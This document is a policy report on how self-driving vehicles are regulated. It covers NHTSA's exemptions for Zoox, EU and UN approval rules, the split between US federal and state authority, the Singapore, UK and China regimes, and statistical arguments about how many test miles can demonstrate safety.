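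Zoox's car carries people at ordinary traffic speeds. The company began with the easier permission, a demonstration exemption, which it applied for on 5 June 2025. NHTSA (2025) granted it on 4 August with 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep any fares. It could operate only in named areas, on roads with posted limits of up to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County, Nevada. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met the agency to discuss the results. It could not operate in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, or in wind above 25 miles per hour.

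These limits on place, time and manner resemble those in state permits, but here a federal agency imposed them through its power over vehicle design. Several conditions went further than California's rules. Zoox had to report a crash or injury within one business day. It had to report a stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane within five business days if the car needed outside help to move. It also had to report each vehicle's mileage every month and cover or remove any label stating that the car met federal standards.

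Zoox filed its commercial application on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it received the demonstration letter. NHTSA announced the grant on 30 July 2026. It was the agency's first Part 555 exemption for a passenger-carrying self-driving vehicle without manual controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's briefing. According to the official record (NHTSA, 2026), the agency granted the exemption on the basis of equal overall safety, for the period from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each year.

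Zoox's exemption is fixed, but one of its terms subjects the cars to "operational authorizations", which NHTSA can rewrite as the software changes. The first authorization requires trained remote assistants to be available at all times and bars the cars from running in bad weather or carrying unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and report each month on events such as disengagements, unexpected lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent danger. Carrier Management adds that the remote operators must be in the United States, that Zoox must publish maps of where it operates, and that it may not sell the cars to the public.

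The exemption does not replace state permission, so Zoox still needs California's own permits before it can charge fares there, as InsideEVs reported.

### Rewriting the standards

On the day it announced the Zoox grant, NHTSA issued an interim rule that lets it decide case by case whether a Part 555 exemption covers vehicles built before the exemption takes effect. Previously, exemptions covered only vehicles built on or after that date, so a company could not move an existing demonstration fleet into paid service. The rule took effect immediately, and NHTSA accepted comments until 30 September 2026.

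NHTSA also wants to make many exemptions unnecessary. In March 2026 it proposed to drop the gear display, defrosting and wiper requirements for self-driving vehicles without manual controls. In April it proposed to let manufacturers put the tyre placard on the left side of a car that has no driver's side, and in June it proposed changes to the brake standard. NHTSA's July announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, adds plans to change the requirements for controls and displays, lighting, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. The agency expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once these changes are complete.

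That may be optimistic for Zoox, because the proposals and plans concern seven of its eight standards but omit Standard 205, on window glass. A car that fails only that standard would still need an exemption.

None of these changes would test how well a car drives. NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated driving systems (ADS) in March 2026, and is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium to support it. Such a standard is difficult to write under American law, because federal standards must be objective, with test procedures that let manufacturers check their own compliance. A maximum stopping distance from a given speed easily meets that requirement, but a rule that a car must drive as carefully as a competent person does not.

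### Type approval in Europe

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires an authority to approve the ADS itself before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle, whether or not the vehicle has a steering wheel. An ordinary car with added self-driving equipment therefore needs this approval in the European Union, though it needs no exemption in the United States.

The approval belongs to a "small series" scheme, which relaxes some type-approval rules on condition that registrations stay low, according to a recital of the amending regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law. For passenger cars, the limit is 1,500 of each type a year across the Union. Member states can still permit tests and local services under their own laws, as Germany does.

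In March 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation to remove the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after its driver gets out, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The change took effect on 24 March. A companion measure, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), allows valet parking systems to be approved in unlimited series. Neither measure lifted the limit for robotaxis.

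On 8 June, European countries signed a declaration of intent to coordinate permits and cross-border trials of autonomous vehicles. The European Commission's official account, *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026), names 18 signatories, while China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026) reported 17. The declaration is much narrower than the China Daily headline suggests, and electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026) calls it non-binding.

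The ministers signed the declaration alongside a meeting of the EU's Transport Council, but the Council itself adopted nothing. The Council of the EU's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a note circulated beforehand, lists the subject under "any other business" and describes the declaration as a framework for cooperation. One aim is for countries to recognize one another's approvals. The declaration did not approve any vehicles or lift any limits. Companies did not have to wait for it, as China Daily reported that Uber had launched a commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb in April.

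The United Nations vehicle forum took the binding step that month, adopting its two instruments on automated driving on 24 June. The United States voted in favour, as did China, Japan and Europe. The UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It will give countries that apply it a common basis for approving an ADS once it takes effect, in January 2027 at the earliest. It does not amend the EU's small-series limit. The American vote changed no federal standard, and NHTSA would have to write the global rules into its own standards. Those rules rely heavily on audits and safety cases, which are hard to turn into the objective tests that American law requires.

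### Slow and small, but closely watched

Good evidence supports the complaint about delay. Sean Duffy, the US transport secretary, said in NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process* that the Part 555 process had been "rightly criticized for taking years". Cruise, the former robotaxi company of General Motors, applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one, according to InsideEVs. Even after NHTSA had streamlined the process, Zoox waited about 11 months, compared with two months for its demonstration letter.

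NHTSA blames slow exemption decisions on long exchanges with applicants and its old practice of setting the terms once for a vehicle's whole life. Operational authorizations should help, because officials need to judge only what the car can do now. However, this means important decisions are made after the public has commented. NHTSA will publish each new authorization, but its guidance describes no further round of comment.

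The limit on numbers has mattered less so far, because Zoox's entire fleet in July 2026 was 105 vehicles. But Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, according to *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026), and the exemption would cover a quarter of that output. A company may hesitate to equip a factory for cars it can deploy only in small numbers, under an exemption it must renew after two years. State approval does not raise the limit. Nevada will let Tesla run 5,000 driverless cars in its first year there, but if they were all Cybercabs, which have no manual controls, a Part 555 exemption would cover only half of them.

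The best evidence that exemptions should carry conditions is an incident at a fire in June 2026. An empty Zoox car drove through heavy smoke into an emergency scene that had no cones around it, braked hard and stopped, and then reversed with a remote worker's guidance. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company told NHTSA five days later because its demonstration exemption required it to. On 8 July it reported a recall of all 105 vehicles to update their software. The report describes no collision, so the federal order that makes companies report crashes probably would not have required Zoox to report the incident. The exemption may not be the only reason for the recall, since NHTSA also wrote to the whole industry that July about driverless cars obstructing emergency crews.

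Conditions also produce data that the agency otherwise lacks. Funk and O'Neil reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, complained that most companies do not report how far their driverless cars travel, which makes a crash rate impossible to calculate. Zoox's demonstration letter required the company to report that distance. Outsiders still have trouble checking the agency's judgement because Zoox's public application has redactions. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said there was "no data behind the promises".

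The weakness of this kind of oversight is that it depends on the car's equipment, not its driving. Zoox must accept weather limits and monthly federal reports because its car has no brake pedal. Waymo runs a much larger fleet with no one at the wheel, but its cars have pedals, so NHTSA has no exemption to attach such terms to. If the agency finishes rewriting the design standards before it has a performance standard, newly built cars like Zoox's could escape those terms too. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, expects the first performance standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029.

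## Which bodies decide, and how national systems divide the work

Waymo needs no federal permission to send an empty car through San Francisco. To carry paying passengers in that car, it needs permission from two state agencies but not from the city, which maintains the streets. KPMG's index scored countries higher if they had a single agency in charge, so this kind of division lowered a country's score.

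Governments split the work in three ways, often at the same time. They split it by level when the national government takes some decisions and a state or city takes others. They split it by subject when one body judges the vehicle and another judges the driver, the road or the fare. They split it by stage when a company must get new permission before it removes the safety driver or lets the public ride. One agency may handle several stages, as in California, where a single department issues all three road permits. A company may then wait repeatedly for the same officials, or get contradictory answers if it must deal with several agencies.

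### The vehicle, the driver and the street

In the United States, the division of authority predates self-driving cars. The federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law. Cities manage most of the streets where robotaxis operate. When software drives, the roles of driver and vehicle merge, which calls this division into question. *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (Canis, 2021), a report for Congress, listed the future of the division among the issues that had kept legislators from agreeing on a law.

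State and federal authority overlap when a state requires driverless cars to give way to fire engines. The requirement is a traffic law, but it also sets a level of performance for vehicle equipment, which is normally a federal responsibility. Vincent (2021), in a paper for the energy-security group SAFE, described a federal system that did not regulate the "driver" of an automated vehicle and a patchwork of state rules that filled the gap. According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, the association of state highway officials accepts that design, construction and performance are a federal obligation, but wants state and local governments to remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road.

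The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act divides authority over vehicle safety standards between the federal government and the states. Once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state or city may keep its own standard on the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. California therefore cannot set a different stopping distance for robotaxi brakes. But no federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives, and this gives states much of their present freedom to set their own rules.

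NHTSA can investigate a company's driving software for defects and require a recall, whatever permits the company holds. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. A software recall usually involves only an update, so it may interrupt service briefly or not at all, whereas a state that suspends a permit takes the company's cars off its roads.

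Heavy trucks also fall under the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates how interstate trucking companies operate, including inspections, drivers' qualifications and driving hours, while NHTSA regulates the truck's design. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the House divides its work in the same way, with the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handling truck operations and the Energy and Commerce Committee handling vehicle safety. A bill covering both robotaxis and driverless trucks therefore needs both committees to agree before it reaches the full House.

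### What states leave to their cities

American cities have only the powers that their states give them, and many states have preempted local regulation of self-driving vehicles, just as federal law can preempt state regulation. Tennessee passed a law in 2015 that stops local governments from banning a vehicle merely because it has self-driving technology. Texas went further in 2017 and barred cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. Florida forbids local taxes, fees and for-hire requirements aimed at these vehicles.

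California reaches a similar result less directly. Its constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has assigned to the Public Utilities Commission, which include robotaxi passenger service. The DMV also does not need a city's consent to issue its permits.

Cities keep their general powers over streets. They set parking rules, mark bus lanes, time traffic signals and close roads for parades, and robotaxis must comply like any other car. A city may also control property that a robotaxi service wants to use, as Clark County's aviation department does at the Las Vegas airport. These powers do not let a city limit the size of a robotaxi fleet or keep driverless cars away from a fire station.

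There is a reasonable case for withholding that power from cities. A robotaxi crossing the Dallas area may pass through several municipalities in half an hour, and a different curfew in each would make the service unworkable. But cities are also the first to deal with a stalled car, since they employ most of the firefighters and traffic officers who have to get round it. In San Francisco, the state issued the permits that let Waymo's cars onto the streets. The city took its complaints about the cars to the federal government in July 2026, after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power cut had drawn public scrutiny (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

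### The federal framework of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 the US Department of Transportation and NHTSA announced a framework with three principles: put the safety of current operations first, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. The first two actions were modest. NHTSA opened its demonstration exemptions to American-built vehicles and amended its crash-reporting order a third time, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

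The reporting order is NHTSA's main way of learning what state-permitted cars do. Before the first version in 2021, NHTSA heard about crashes through the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. The third amendment no longer requires companies to report some types of crash that seldom led to follow-up, or to file a monthly report when they have nothing to declare. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's contact with companies under the order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. NHTSA is now drafting a rule to make the reporting duty part of its regulations.

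Neither the framework nor the broader national strategy that followed on 3 September 2026, for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, took power from any state. The strategy replaces the department's policy statements on automated vehicles going back to 2016, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it is not a rulemaking and creates no binding obligations. The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026), lists four objectives: safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and corridors that let vehicles cross state lines easily. For the corridors, the department promises to "convene national stakeholders", which suggests that it lacks the power to give orders. *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the corridors as freight routes and also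 covers plans for rules on driverless trucks.

### A driving test for software

NHTSA's attempt to write a performance standard for automated driving, begun in March 2026, is the work most likely to move power towards the federal government. According to Claims Journal, Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Bloomberg that NHTSA would first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" (things a car must be able to do in traffic), with tests to measure them. One candidate may be slowing and stopping for school buses, which Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to do.

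Much work remains on federal tests for self-driving cars. For a school-bus test, for example, NHTSA would have to specify the bus, its lights, the road layout, the approach speed and the distance at which the car must stop, because federal standards must be objective. A car might pass on a dry track and still fail to detect a real bus half hidden by a truck. Adding scenarios would narrow the gap between the test and the road, but each would need its own objective procedure. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also noted a lack of consensus on the criteria for evaluating self-driving systems.

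If NHTSA finishes such a standard, the existing preemption clause would apply without a new act of Congress, and a state could no longer set a different test for the same aspect of driving. NHTSA has said it wants this result and expects its research consortium to inform "a single national standard" that ends the patchwork of state rules.

It is uncertain how many state rules would be displaced. A rule that made cars stop for school buses at a different distance probably would be. California's requirement of 50,000 test miles is harder to classify, because it doesn't specify how a car must behave. The state could defend it as a condition for using the road, while a manufacturer could argue that it is in effect a performance standard. State rules on insurance, registration and traffic fines seem more likely to survive, because states have always controlled these areas. Courts would have to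 settle the cases in between, and until they did, companies might face both state and federal rules.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could divide the authority itself, and has been trying to for almost a decade. The House passed a self-driving bill by voice vote in September 2017. A Senate committee reported a different bill that November, but it never reached the floor because some senators objected to overriding state laws and to exempting large numbers of vehicles from safety standards, according to Canis.

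Robert Latta introduced the current bill for passenger vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, on 5 February 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 7390*, 2026). Five days later a House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, the Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she predicted that a bipartisan law would eventually come (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The 23 votes must have come from a subcommittee, because the full Energy and Commerce Committee, to which Smart Cities Dive attributed the vote, has more than fifty members.

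Summaries of the bill differ on which state and local rules it would override. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) says that it would preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a narrower bar on state or local rules that prohibit deployment. New York's requirement for a licensed driver would be at risk under either reading. California's permits would also be at risk under the broader reading, but under the narrower one the state might keep its permits and reporting duties as long as they did not amount to a ban.

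Legislation on self-driving trucks has made more progress. On 22 May 2026 the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. Peters and colleagues wrote in the headline of their alert that the House had passed the bill, but their text shows that only the committee had voted. The bill would give the department two years to develop a national safety standard, under which a manufacturer would use a safety case to show that its truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. A person would still have to ride in trucks carrying placarded hazardous materials and in vehicles carrying mainly children. Remote staff and dispatchers would have to be in the United States.

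On preemption, the truck bill builds on existing federal powers. Federal officials can already set aside a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if it has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. Peters and colleagues read the bill as confirming that this power covers self-driving trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says only that the bill could preempt at least some state and local rules. California's million-mile testing requirement for driverless trucks would be an obvious target, though the state could argue that the requirement has a safety benefit.

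Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, has also called for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority", in a letter that Holland & Knight (2026) quoted in July. Companies that joined would presumably answer to federal conditions instead of state ones, which would give them an obvious reason to volunteer in strict states but little reason to do so in Texas. The letter also calls for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing.

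None of these proposals had become law when Congress passed a stopgap in early September to keep transport programmes running until 11 December 2026. Kimble (2026), writing for Wisconsin's road builders, expected the full transport bill to be delayed until at least winter. The Eno Center for Transportation thought this Congress was unlikely to pass a law on passenger vehicles, partly because neither party had settled its position on jobs or on overriding the states. Any bill that has not passed when the session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

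### Singapore's single authority

Singapore has no states and no city government separate from the national one, so authority is not split between levels of government. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), a statutory body under the transport ministry, plans roads, registers vehicles, licenses bus and taxi services, and authorizes self-driving trials.

Parliament created the legal basis in February 2017 by amending the Road Traffic Act. The amendment provided for motor vehicles without a human driver and let the transport minister make rules for trials that set aside parts of the Act. The Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules followed in August. They prohibit trials without authorization from the LTA, which can attach conditions to each trial. A company must carry liability insurance or, failing that, deposit at least S$1.5 million with the authority. Its vehicles must record data,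 and it must report accidents.

The government called this arrangement a sandbox, a temporary scheme in which a regulator relaxes ordinary law to learn what permanent rules should contain. The minister told Parliament that it would last five years, after which the government would propose permanent legislation or ask for an extension. Companies were still testing under the 2017 rules in 2025.

Trials began in 2015 on about 6 kilometres of road in one-north, a research and business district. By 2017 the test network covered 67 kilometres, including a university campus and nearby science parks. In October 2019 the authority opened all public roads in the west of the island to trials, more than 1,000 kilometres in total. These figures don't show how many kilometres any one company used.

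Before a new vehicle can drive on public roads, it must pass Milestone 1, a test on a closed circuit run with Nanyang Technological University. Engineers check basic manoeuvres, obedience to traffic rules and the safety driver's ability to take over. The vehicle then moves to public roads with that driver on board, and the company must satisfy the LTA again before removing the driver. Singapore examines the vehicle at this point, whereas California counts miles. The examination gives officials direct evidence of what the vehicle can do, but a short test on a known circuit can miss rare events that tens of thousands of miles might reveal.

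Having a single authority, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), should reduce delays between offices in Singapore. But the LTA also judges the safety of services it wants and whose operators it selects. In September 2025 it chose the transport companies Grab and ComfortDelGro to run self-driving shuttles in Punggol, a residential district, with safety staff on board at first. Companies that the LTA refuses and residents who distrust its approvals have no other transport agency to turn to.

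### Britain's coordinating office and its new permits

Britain set up a joint unit of its transport and business departments in 2015, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV). Its staff develop policy and manage public research funding for the technology. CCAV cannot license a vehicle or order a trial off the road, though it gives companies a single place to start and looks like the sort of dedicated agency that an index would reward.

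For years it hardly needed such powers, because Britain required no special permit for trials. Under the government's code of practice, a company may test any level of automation on any public road if it obeys existing law. A driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, must be ready, able and willing to take control, and the vehicle must be roadworthy and insured. Under the code, companies should also prepare a safety case, publish a version of it, and talk to local authorities and emergency services before they start. These steps are not legal duties, but a court could take a company's failure to follow them into account after a crash.

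Two kinds of trial need further permission. A vehicle that breaks construction rules, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs a Vehicle Special Order, which the Vehicle Certification Agency handles for the transport secretary. A company that wants to carry paying passengers comes under taxi, private-hire or bus law, all written for vehicles with drivers.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces many of these improvised arrangements. The transport secretary authorizes a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The safety principles used in these decisions must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

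A separate part of the Act sets up permits for passenger services. These can cover both the deployment of vehicles that already drive themselves and trials that aim to develop such vehicles. Each permit lasts up to five years and specifies where the service may run, with which vehicles and on what conditions. Services running under a permit are exempt from taxi, private-hire and bus legislation. The transport secretary grants permits in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments have corresponding powers over taxi-like services.

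The Act gives local bodies a veto over permits. If a service resembles a taxi or private-hire car, the national authority may not grant the permit until every licensing authority in the proposed area has consented. If it resembles a bus, the relevant local body must consent where it runs a franchised network. Ministers must also consult the emergency services and road authorities, but those bodies cannot block the permit.

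The burden of the consent rule varies by place. In London, a robotaxi company needs the agreement of Transport for London alone. In Greater Manchester, ten councils licensed taxis separately when Parliament passed the Act, so a company that wanted to serve the whole conurbation would have needed ten consents. If one council had refused, the company might still have gone ahead, but without serving that council's area. San Francisco has no comparable power, and Texas law denies one to its cities.

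In June 2025 the government said it would open the permit scheme to small pilots in spring 2026, before the entire system was in place. It planned to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### China's ministries and their city counterparts

China divides authority over self-driving vehicles among three main ministries, and each city repeats this division. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicles manufacturers may produce and sell. The Ministry of Public Security, through the traffic police, handles registration, number plates and offences. The Ministry of Transport regulates commercial transport of people and goods.

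The three issued joint rules for road testing in 2018 and revised them in 2021. The national rules describe the process, but a company applies to a city or province, where the local industry, police and transport departments review applications together. The company first tests its vehicle on a closed site and obtains a report from a third-party testing body. It then submits a declaration that the vehicle is safe. Once the local departments have confirmed the declaration, the police issue temporary plates.

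Carrying passengers is a later stage, which the rules call "demonstration application". To reach it, a vehicle must have driven itself for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) in the proposed area without a traffic violation or a crash for which it was responsible. California requires 50,000 miles before a driverless test, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because China's applies to a stage with safety staff on board. Chinese cities can also add their own requirements.

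China's national rules assumed a person in the vehicle, so cities had to work out how to allow vehicles without one. As a result, a service that is routine in one city can be unlawful in another. Shenzhen used its special legislative powers to pass a local law in 2022. Beijing set up a demonstration zone in its south-eastern suburbs in 2020 and moved the safety operator in steps from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back, and then out of the car. In December 2023 the transport ministry issued guidance allowing fully automated taxis to rely on remote operators if the city government agrees, with no more than three vehicles for each operator.

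In August 2026 China introduced its first mandatory national safety standard for vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). Two more bodies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Standardization Administration, approved the standard, and the industry ministry published it. An automated driving system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver can take over, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond.

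If NHTSA keeps to its timetable, China will have a binding national standard for automated driving well before the United States. A manufacturer that meets the standard will still need a city's agreement to run a driverless service there, much as Zoox needs California's permits in addition to its federal exemption.

### How many approvals, and who can stop the trial

Suppose a company wants to offer the public free rides within one city, with nobody in the driver's seat. It has fitted an ADS to an ordinary car, which keeps its steering wheel and pedals and already meets national equipment rules. The table counts only the permissions specific to self-driving, so it excludes ordinary registration, insurance and staff members' own licences.

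| Place | Permissions | Who can stop the trial |
|---|---|---|
| California | Three: DMV permits for testing with a driver and without one, then the utilities commission's authorization for passengers | Either state agency, by suspending its permission |
| Texas | One: authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles | The same department, after notice and a chance to correct the problem |
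| Singapore | Two: an LTA authorization with a safety driver, then approval to remove that driver | The LTA |
| London | One permit from the transport secretary, which requires Transport for London's consent | The transport secretary; Transport for London can refuse at the outset |
| A large Chinese city | Typically four: a confirmed road test, police plates, approval to carry passengers, and approval to remove the safety operator | The city departments, including the police |

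NHTSA could also demand a recall in California or Texas. A purpose-built car without manual controls would also need a federal exemption in those states, and probably a Vehicle Special Order in London.

The number of permissions a company needs does not correspond to the number of agencies. Singapore requires more permissions than Texas, though both have one body in charge. Needing few permissions does not necessarily make a test easy to arrange. London's single permit requires two public bodies to agree, while a Chinese company may get its four approvals from departments that sit on the same committee. The time each decision takes probably matters more to a company than the number of permissions or agencies, and statutes rarely specify it.

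The power to stop a trial shows more clearly how each system divides authority. California's DMV and utilities commission can each halt a passenger service without the other's agreement. In Singapore, stopping a trial depends on one authority recognizing that it approved the trial too early. Transport for London has its main influence before a service begins, so if street conditions worsen later, it must persuade the transport secretary to act.

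The term "dedicated agency" covers very different bodies. CCAV works only on this technology but has no regulatory power. The LTA has that power, but it is a general transport regulator that also runs the taxi and bus systems. NHTSA is a general regulator with a specialist unit, the Office of Automation Safety, whose exemptions division handles applications like Zoox's. The office that runs Beijing's demonstration zone comes closest to combining specialization with regulatory power, since it deals only with automated driving and issues testing approvals, but its authority ends at the edge of the zone and the police still control the plates. An index that gives CCAV and the LTA the same mark for having an agency does not distinguish an adviser from a licensing authority.

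## Theoretical arguments about test limits and divided authority

California requires 50,000 supervised miles before driverless testing, and Texas requires none. Singapore leaves approval to one authority, while California splits it between two state agencies. Legal texts don't show which arrangement works better, but statisticians, engineers and legal scholars have reasoned about what each should achieve, and some of their reasoning is precise enough to check.

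### What a clean record can prove

The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They estimated how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was about 0.0000000109.

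Imagine a car exactly this dangerous on every mile. It completes one mile without a death with probability R = 1 − F, and n miles with probability Rⁿ. A clean record is evidence of something better only if a car this dangerous would seldom achieve one. The usual standard, 95% confidence, sets "seldom" at 5%:

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If one death occurs during the test, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million. At that pace, the 2,500 cars that Zoox may now deploy in a year would need about six months. But those cars would already be in service, so the distance becomes practical to cover only after the deployment that the test was supposed to precede.

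Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse. If the car's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate were 5% lower, the study would need 215 billion miles. Tests based on more common events require less driving. A car could be shown to match the human rate of reported injuries after 3.9 million miles without one, and the human rate of reported crashes after 1.6 million miles without one.

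All these figures use a national average, which suits a car that drives everywhere. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that death rates per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous types of road. They also give a British rate of one death per 192 million miles. The same formula requires about 575 million miles of testing at that rate, because the test gets longer as human drivers get safer.

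California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is too short to measure the risk of deaths. A car a hundred times as deadly as a human driver would finish that distance without killing anyone about 95% of the time. The minimum is a little more useful for crashes, since it can expose a very poor system, though it can't show that a system is good. Human drivers average about 0.1 reported crashes per 50,000 miles, so a car that crashed ten times as often would have about a 60% chance of at least one crash over that distance, if no safety driver stepped in to prevent it.

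Kalra and Paddock start from complete ignorance about the car, which is arguably too harsh. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, let an assessor begin with some confidence, based for instance on checks of a simple backup system that stops the car. They then assume the worst about everything the assessor has not specified. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human starts at 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles of clean driving to roughly double those odds. One who is only 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles to multiply the odds by 171.

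A follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), found that after 43 deaths the method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. The method also depends on the initial 90%, which usually comes from the company's own safety case. A regulator who accepts that figure is relying on the judgment of the company's engineers for that part of the case, instead of on miles driven.

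Software updates weaken every version of the calculation, because a record from older software may not describe the current car. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, add that a company can accumulate easy miles without driving in the risky parts of its operational design domain (ODD). This supports California's requirement for miles "throughout" the domain, although the word is vague.

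### Harm and knowledge come from the same miles

A cap on test miles limits expected deaths, which equal the death rate multiplied by the distance driven, but it also limits what anyone can learn from the tests. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's assumptions to a car as safe as a human driver and to one five times as deadly.

| Miles driven | Expected deaths, as safe as a human | Expected deaths, five times as deadly | Chance of no deaths, as safe as a human | Chance of no deaths, five times as deadly |
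|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 58% |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 5.5 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 275 million | 3.0 | 15 | 5% | Under 0.001% |

A record of no deaths after 10 million miles is weak evidence of safety, since even the dangerous car kills no one in that distance more often than not. By 100 million miles, the dangerous car has almost certainly killed someone, and probably several people. A regulator who stopped the test at 10 million miles would have prevented about five deaths on average, but would not have learned which of the two cars was on the road.

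Limits on time and place involve a different trade-off. A ban on night driving prevents all harm at night, but even 100 million daytime miles provide very little evidence of how the car performs in the dark. The company must eventually drive at night to find out, so the ban only postpones that risk, ideally until the software is better.

Koopman and Wagner describe a cyclic dependency in which only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. They would let a company deploy if thorough testing, sound engineering and a strong safety culture supported a reasonable expectation of safety, and if the company then monitored its cars closely and fixed problems before anyone died. Monitoring near misses is central to this plan because they are more frequent than crashes. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar position from the statistics.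 They recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and rules that officials revise at scheduled reviews as evidence comes in.

If they are right, the number of limits a government sets matters less than whether a company can lift them by producing evidence. California's permits partly work this way, since a company can add night testing after 25,000 supervised miles. The state's new hard-braking reports also provide near-miss data, though they leave out the slower streets.

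### The price of waiting

Delaying self-driving cars also harms people if the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare a policy that allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over about 15 years, the 10% policy still saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

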